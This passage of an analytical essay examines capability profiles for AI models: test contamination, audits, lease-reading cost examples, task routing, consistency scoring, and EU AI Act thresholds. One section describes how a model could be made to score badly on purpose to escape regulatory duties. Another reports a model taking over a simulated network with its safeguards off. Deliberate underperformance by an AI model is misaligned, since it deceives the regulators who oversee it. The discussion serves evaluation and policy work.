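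Longer tests help with all three problems. With 400 questions per column, the typical error falls to 2.5 points and ten leaked questions add only 2.5 points, but the test costs four times as much to run. The "augmented" subscores that some exam designers favour would cost nothing extra. They would lower high scores that came from luck or rigging, but also those that reflect a real strength.

Profiles that report bands instead of numbers also give developers a reason to focus on scores just below a boundary. American schools used to be judged by the percentage of pupils above a pass mark, and some teachers concentrated on pupils just below it, although Ho and Polikoff note that other studies did not find this effect. Similarly, if "good" started at 65 for safety, a developer whose model scored 64 would have a reason to work on that last point and ignore scores far from any boundary.

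### Private and fresh questions

Testers most often deal with contamination by keeping questions private. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private material in its index to 40 per cent, and version 5 raised it to 60 per cent. The private material includes all of some tests, such as AA-Briefcase, but only the solutions to CritPt's physics problems.

Test questions are hard to keep private when the model is closed, because the tester has to send them to the developer's computers, where the developer could save them. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who serve their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive there. Contracts can forbid developers to keep test questions, and if the tester keeps the solutions private, a developer who saves the questions still has to work out the answers. But after several model releases,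 a tester should assume that the test has become less private.

Secrecy also prevents readers from checking whether the questions are sensible or the marking is right. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats any evaluation that hides part of the process as private, including Chatbot Arena and the leaderboards of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Private tests conflict with Burnell and colleagues' request for results on every question. A tester could reconcile secrecy with that request by publishing each set of questions after retiring it.

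Texas did something close to this by publishing its questions after each test and writing new ones every year. Scores on the state test still rose much faster than scores on NAEP, because the new questions had much the same format and content as the old. New questions prevent memorisation, but they also have to vary in style to prevent tuning. For contracts, a tester might ask for a list of risks one year and a redrafted clause the next. Varying the style makes scores harder to compare over time, and at $200 per expert question, a new set for the ten-column profile would cost $200,000.

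### Outside testers and fixed lists

Who gives the test matters as well as what is in it. In Texas, teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, while trained outsiders ran NAEP. But independent testers are not always neutral. LMArena depends on developers to supply the models it tests, and some of the researchers who criticised it worked for one of those developers.

An outside tester could check a profile by picking three of its ten columns at random after the developer has published, and testing only those with new questions. If the three scores came out 6 points lower on average, readers would have reason to discount the other seven by a similar amount. The discount would be rough, since a developer may have inflated some columns more than others. Small audits are also noisy. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade, and Reardon and colleagues put the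 reliability of its two-year trends at 0.49. Combining NAEP with the state results gave them more accurate estimates than NAEP alone, so a small audit is most useful for correcting the developer's figures.

A fixed reporting list would address selective publication. Developers, or a body that sets rules for them, would agree on the columns before testing, and every column would be published, including those with bad scores. Singh and colleagues want a similar rule for versions of a model, under which every score would be published permanently and developers could test perhaps three private versions at a time. By their figures, a developer with three identical versions could expect to gain about 9 points from luck, compared with 22 for a developer with 27 versions.

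But a fixed list also tells developers what to train for, which brings back Holmström and Milgrom's problem for everything not on it. One solution is to fix the abilities and leave the tasks open. The list might include contracts, for example, while the tester decides only after the model's release whether to use leases, loan agreements or employment contracts. Because some kinds of contract are harder than others, scores would then vary more from one release to the next unless the tester also ran older models on the new tasks. The list will need changes as models reach full marks on some columns. If its keepers schedule those changes in advance, a developer cannot drop a column just because its latest model did badly on it.

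## What buyers and regulators could do with a profile

A buyer who trusts a published profile still has to use it to choose a model. Suppose a property company wants a language model to read 1,000 leases a month, extract the dates and sums of money from each, and flag any unusual clause. It is considering two models, C and D, whose profiles use demand levels like ADeLe's. A model's score is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

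| | Reading | Arithmetic | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Model D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The models would tie on a headline score, so the company rates the abilities each task requires. Finding the dates and sums requires level 1 in both reading and arithmetic. Spotting unusual clauses requires level 2 in reading and level 3 in law.

The company can then estimate success rates with the rough formula that Zhou and colleagues tried. It converts each gap between score and demand to a probability, then takes the geometric mean of those probabilities. On unusual clauses, Model D scores 2 levels above the reading demand (a probability of 0.88) and level with the law demand (0.50), so its estimated success rate is √(0.88 × 0.50), or 66 per cent.

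The next step is to add prices. Model C costs 50 cents per task and Model D costs 5 cents. A wrong date or sum costs the company $20 to put right, and a missed clause costs it $100 on average. For 1,000 leases, the figures are:

| Task | Model | Success rate | Fees | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and sums | C | 92% | $500 | $1,600 | $2,100 |
| | D | 97% | $50 | $600 | $650 |
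| Unusual clauses | C | 88% | $500 | $12,000 | $12,500 |
| | D | 66% | $50 | $34,000 | $34,050 |

Using model C for everything costs $14,600, and using model D for everything costs $34,700. Giving the dates to D and the clauses to C costs $13,150. Moving the clauses to D as well would save $450 in fees but add $22,000 in error costs.

The company should also compare the models with a person. A paralegal who charges $15 a lease and handles 98 per cent of the clauses correctly would cost $17,000, including the cost of errors, which is $4,500 more than C. But if a missed clause costs more than $145, instead of $100, the paralegal is cheaper.

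These estimates are too rough to decide the purchase, since the formula is typically off by about 11 points. If C's real success rate on clauses were 77 per cent, its errors would cost $23,000 and the company would do better with the paralegal. The company should test whether C exceeds the break-even rate of 83.5 per cent by trying it on leases its lawyers have already reviewed. If C handles 88 of 100 leases correctly, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 82 to 94 per cent, which includes the break-even rate. The same success rate on 400 leases gives an interval of about 85 to 91 per cent, which is enough to decide because all of it is above the break-even rate.

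### What choosing by task gains

In this example, splitting the work cost about a tenth less than using C alone. Whether real buyers would save as much depends on how often other models beat the top-ranked one at particular tasks.

The best model overall is often not the best at a particular task. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 33 models on 21 datasets and found that no model led in every domain. *CoEval* (2026) ranked six models separately on clinical, coding, legal and mathematical tasks. The rankings barely agreed, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model with the best overall rank came first only on the legal tasks. The exact figure for agreement deserves little weight, because the study covered few models and used other language models as judges.

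Averages can also favour models that are never the best at anything. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) showed this with a benchmark of 27 models that make predictions from tables of data, tested on 51 datasets. They added an imaginary model that ranked sixth on every dataset, and it came first overall on two common measures. Another imaginary model came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, but missed the top ten on four of five measures. The first model is a sensible default for someone with many unknown tasks, but a buyer with one known task may be better off with the second.

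The most direct test of choosing models by task is *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026). Fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 294 questions of seven types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran every question twice and counted it as correct only if the model got it right both times. The best single model, Claude Opus 5, answered 245 questions correctly for $7.69. Lee then drew up a fixed table that assigned one model to each combination of task type and language. Following the table gave 262 correct answers for $3.33.

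The 17 extra correct answers are probably an overestimate, because Lee chose the models and scored the table on the same questions. Each combination had only 14 questions. If 14 equally good models each had an 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one of them got all 14 right and looked like a specialist by luck. Lee calls the 262 an upper-bound estimate and does not claim that the 17-question lead would hold on new questions. Each task type also came from a single source, so the table may partly match models to benchmarks instead of to kinds of work.

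The evidence is stronger for saving money than for improving accuracy. When Lee sent all the coding questions to a cheaper model, Grok 4.3, using the table still produced 259 correct answers, for 51 cents, about a fifteenth of what Opus 5 cost. The difference between 259 and 262 is too small to separate from chance. On most kinds of task in the study, several models did equally well, so a buyer could choose the cheapest, and a profile with separate columns can show where that is safe.

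Other data also suggest a modest gain in accuracy. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists averages from LLMRouterBench's tests of small models. The best single model scored 68.0, and choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight raised the average to 73.1. The best router, a program that chooses a model for each question, scored 71.9. In a separate test with large models, Li and colleagues found that several routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did no better than the best single model.

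With perfect hindsight about every question, the small models together would have scored 91.6. Such figures include lucky guesses, though some researchers treat them as a sign of how much buyers are missing. If 20 models guess at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is over 99 per cent. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this luck using ten attempts per question by 21 models on 16 benchmarks. It reports that ideal choices would remove 54 per cent of errors, but that figure averages the reductions on each benchmark, which gives a lot of weight to tests that models had nearly mastered. The average score rose from 82.4 to 88.8 per cent, which removes about 36 per cent of all errors. Most of the paper's researchers work at Martian, a company that sells routing. Since nobody can choose perfectly in advance, choosing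 by task should gain buyers a few points of accuracy, and often a much lower bill.

### Being right every time

Two models with the same success rate can also fail in different ways, and the property company would need different precautions for each. Suppose both read 97 per cent of dates correctly, but the first always fails on the 3 leases in 100 that are handwritten, while the second has a 3 per cent chance of failing on any lease. With the first model, the company can give handwritten leases to a person. With the second, it can run every lease twice and have someone check the disagreements, which leaves about 1 lease in 1,000 wrong both times if the errors are independent.

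*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, measures this kind of consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

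Kelly and colleagues scored 18 models in three ways. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try, and 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score on this strict measure, 92.4 per cent, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The least consistent of the 18 models scored 80 points lower on the strict measure than when one success was enough.

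The best models could do every kind of task in the exam, as their perfect lenient scores show, but they sometimes failed. A profile with one average per column would put all five within two points of each other, while the strict measure spreads them over about 12 points, from 80.5 to 92.4.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy work, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Pictures account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the failures matter less to a company that works only with text. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

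Inconsistency also occurs outside trick questions. Lee's two runs used identical settings, including the one meant to remove randomness, yet 5.4 per cent of the individual results changed between them. *CreditAudit* (2026) criticises public leaderboards for usually reporting one score per benchmark, which shows little about how consistently a model behaves when the conditions of use change. A profile could address both problems by giving, in each column, the success rate on a single try and the share of tasks the model gets right every time.

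### Testing on the buyer's own work

The property company ended up testing Model C on its own leases, so it might not have needed the profile. Some evidence suggests that a trial on the task itself predicts performance better than published scores do. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) compared ten small models at picking out medical terms from clinical text. The models' results in an early trial on that task predicted their final ranking better than two general benchmarks did. Rankings on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, had a Kendall's tau of 0.64 with the final results, which is still useful for narrowing a list. For IFEval, a test of following instructions, tau was 0.57, which could have been due to chance with only eight models to compare.

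Some requirements are also too specific for any public test. *CAPE* (2025) points out that a benchmark score of 78 per cent cannot show whether a model will follow a company's compliance rules or pass a difficult case to a person at the right moment. It proposes a public registry that lists which stated requirements each model meets. The registry would suit rules that many companies share, such as keeping personal data out of answers, but each company would still have to check whether a model follows the rules specific to that company.

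Buyers often underestimate how large a trial has to be. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that a test with 100 tasks can reliably detect a difference between two models only if it is about 17 percentage points or more. Models C and D are 22 points apart on unusual clauses, so 100 leases would probably show which is better. They are only 5 points apart on dates and sums, and detecting that difference would take more than 300 leases for each model. The company would need fewer leases if it ran both models on the same ones, because it could concentrate on those where the models disagree.

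The same paper recommends testing each model inside the software the buyer will use, because software that works better with one model can work worse with another. It also warns buyers to grade an agent's output themselves rather than accept its report that it has finished a job. Like public benchmarks, a private test becomes too easy over time and needs new tasks.

A good trial is therefore the best evidence a buyer can get about a known task. But lawyers have to prepare the answers, and no company can afford to do this for a hundred models. A trial also covers only the work the company does now. If the company starts buying land abroad next year, its lease trial will be little help, while a profile with columns for translation and foreign law might show that the company needs a different model.

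### Why a legal threshold favours one number

A buyer can weight the task scores in a profile according to the job. A regulator who wants to put extra duties on the most capable models has to divide models into two groups, and developers need to know in advance which group a model will fall into. A single score with a cut-off does this. With a profile of ten scores, the regulator also has to reduce them to one yes-or-no rule by deciding whether a model counts if it passes the cut-off on one task, on most tasks or on average.

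The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 applies that label to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Annex XIII resembles a profile, but it has no formula for combining the criteria, so a developer can't use it to calculate whether the Commission will designate a model.

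Training compute is attractive mainly because it is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. Two developers who use the same amount of compute can end up with very different models if one has better data.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested measuring capability directly. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. It combines results on four public benchmarks, each with its own weight:

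| Benchmark | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Competition mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

To get a model's score, a regulator writes each of the four results as a fraction (80 per cent is 0.80), multiplies it by its weight, adds up the products and subtracts 5.25. The weights come from the first principal component of 33 models' results, which captured 69 per cent of the variation. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example reference model.

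Take two models, E and F:

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 80% | 70% | 80% | 0% | 0.96 | Escapes |
| Model F | 70% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 1.43 | Caught |

Model E's score is 2.08 + 2.29 + 1.84 + 0 − 5.25, or 0.96. It scores far higher than Model F in science and higher in mathematics, but it cannot program, so its total falls just below the threshold. A regulator worried about help with chemical weapons would have more reason to examine E than F. A plain average of the four tests gives the same result, with E at 57.5, GPT-4o at 63.8 and F at 68.8, so the weights are not the cause. Any formula that lets a high score on one test offset a low score on another can produce such cases.

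### Deliberately low scores

Models as uneven as E are rare, but the formula gives developers a reason to build one on purpose. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 2.79 in the study. If it had failed every HumanEval task, it would have scored 0.91, which is below the threshold.

The study's screening procedure would make evasion even easier. To save small developers the cost of running every test, it exempts a model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro, or that does poorly on the science and mathematics tests that follow. Models E and F both score high enough to reach the full calculation. But o1-preview, which scored 81 per cent on MMLU-Pro, could have avoided the calculation by scoring 64.

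Hobbhahn and colleagues describe how a developer could lower a model's scores by training it to do badly on the tests, or by testing a good model badly, for example with poor tools. They would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and they expect statistical checks and whistleblowers to expose some offenders. They specify the prompts and the number of runs for the question-and-answer tests in detail, which leaves little room for bad testing, but tests of agents leave more. If the regulator gets a much better result using the developer's stated methods, the regulator's result counts.

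They also argue that a low score would damage a developer's reputation with customers. This argument was more convincing when developers advertised their models with these four benchmarks. The launches of autumn 2026 featured newer tests, so a developer could report a poor MMLU-Pro score to the regulator while showing customers an excellent result on a different test.

Honest mistakes can have the same effect as cheating. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model at the time, scored −2.66 in the study, below a small Llama 2 model, because it kept reaching the length limit before giving an answer. Scores near the threshold are another problem. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and about 2 more percentage points on any one of the four tests would have put it level with GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the ranking of the models changed little when they removed a benchmark or added noise, but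 a small change in score could still move a model this close to the threshold across it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the calculation as a proof of concept with many known faults. They say that nobody has fully shown how to interpret such a score and that studies of other models and benchmarks have found different numbers of factors. They take no position on whether the method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and they want any policy that uses it to let a better method replace it.

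They also recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the three best models came within a point of full marks. The study suggested that by July 2025 a stronger model such as o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Since then the tests have lost most of their ability to distinguish leading models. In Fowler and colleagues' data, the best model scored 94 per cent on GPQA-diamond.

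Raising the threshold follows from the Act's definition of high-impact capability, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. The label is therefore norm-referenced, like an IQ score, with other models as the norm group. A model can lose it without changing, because competitors have overtaken it. That makes sense if the aim is to watch the frontier, where unfamiliar risks are likely to appear first, but less sense for a known danger, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model comes out.

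### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

Regulators and developers tend to set a separate threshold for each known danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025, has developers assess four risks separately: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The EU uses a single number to decide which developers face the extra duties, but the duties themselves involve something closer to a profile.

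Developers' own safety frameworks also assess models area by area. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and stay below the High level in biology or AI self-improvement, so OpenAI can match its safeguards to each area. These levels are criterion-referenced, meaning they describe what a model could help someone do, regardless of how other models perform.

On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute built with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. In April, the best model available had only just managed to take over a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50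 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Twelve successes out of 12 make a true success rate below 78 per cent unlikely. But the conditions favoured the model. AISI tested it with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the network had no security team to respond, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result describes what the underlying model can do, which matters if somebody steals it or gets round the safeguards, but an ordinary customer, using it with the safeguards on, would get much less help.

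The Joint Research Centre formula would have shown almost none of this change, because none of its four benchmarks involves breaking into computer systems. Even a composite that included cybersecurity would dilute the change, and a model that improved slightly at everything could get the same total.

Regulators also need a different statistic from buyers. The property company needs to know how often a model gets a lease right, whereas a regulator needs to know whether an attacker can get a model to succeed at all. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and is easy to repeat, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks are poorly suited to early warning because they measure average performance. It recommends testing what an agent can do with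 ample resources, including a person to help it past incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. A profile for regulators would therefore report the best result skilled testers could get, while a profile for buyers would report the typical result and the most consistent one.

### Publishing scores for dangerous abilities

Detailed scores for dangerous abilities could help criminals choose a model for, say, cyberattacks. The risk is greatest for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. A malicious user would learn little from a single biology score that they couldn't find out by trying the model, but separate scores for each step in growing a pathogen would show them which steps the model can help with and where they would need an expert. The test questions can also be dangerous, because a good question about a laboratory procedure may explain what usually goes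 wrong.

There is also a strong case for publishing, because the people who run hospitals and power grids need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the AISI result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. If scores were kept secret, the public would also have to take developers' word that a model is below a threshold, and developers have an interest in saying so.

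The balance of benefits and risks from publishing scores differs between fields. In cybersecurity, defenders use the same skills as attackers, and developers already advertise them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's full marks on ExploitBench. Another published score therefore gives attackers little new information, and defenders can respond by patching their software. In biology, far fewer customers need the most dangerous skills, and a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

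A reasonable compromise would be to publish the level a model has reached in each dangerous area, along with the test settings and the name of whoever ran the test. The questions, the results on individual steps and the details of successful attacks would go only to regulators and approved outside testers. A level such as "Critical" is enough for a hospital to act on and gives an attacker no instructions. People without access to the restricted material could not recalculate the level, so its credibility would depend on testers who can run the model without safeguards and publish their conclusion even if the developer disagrees.
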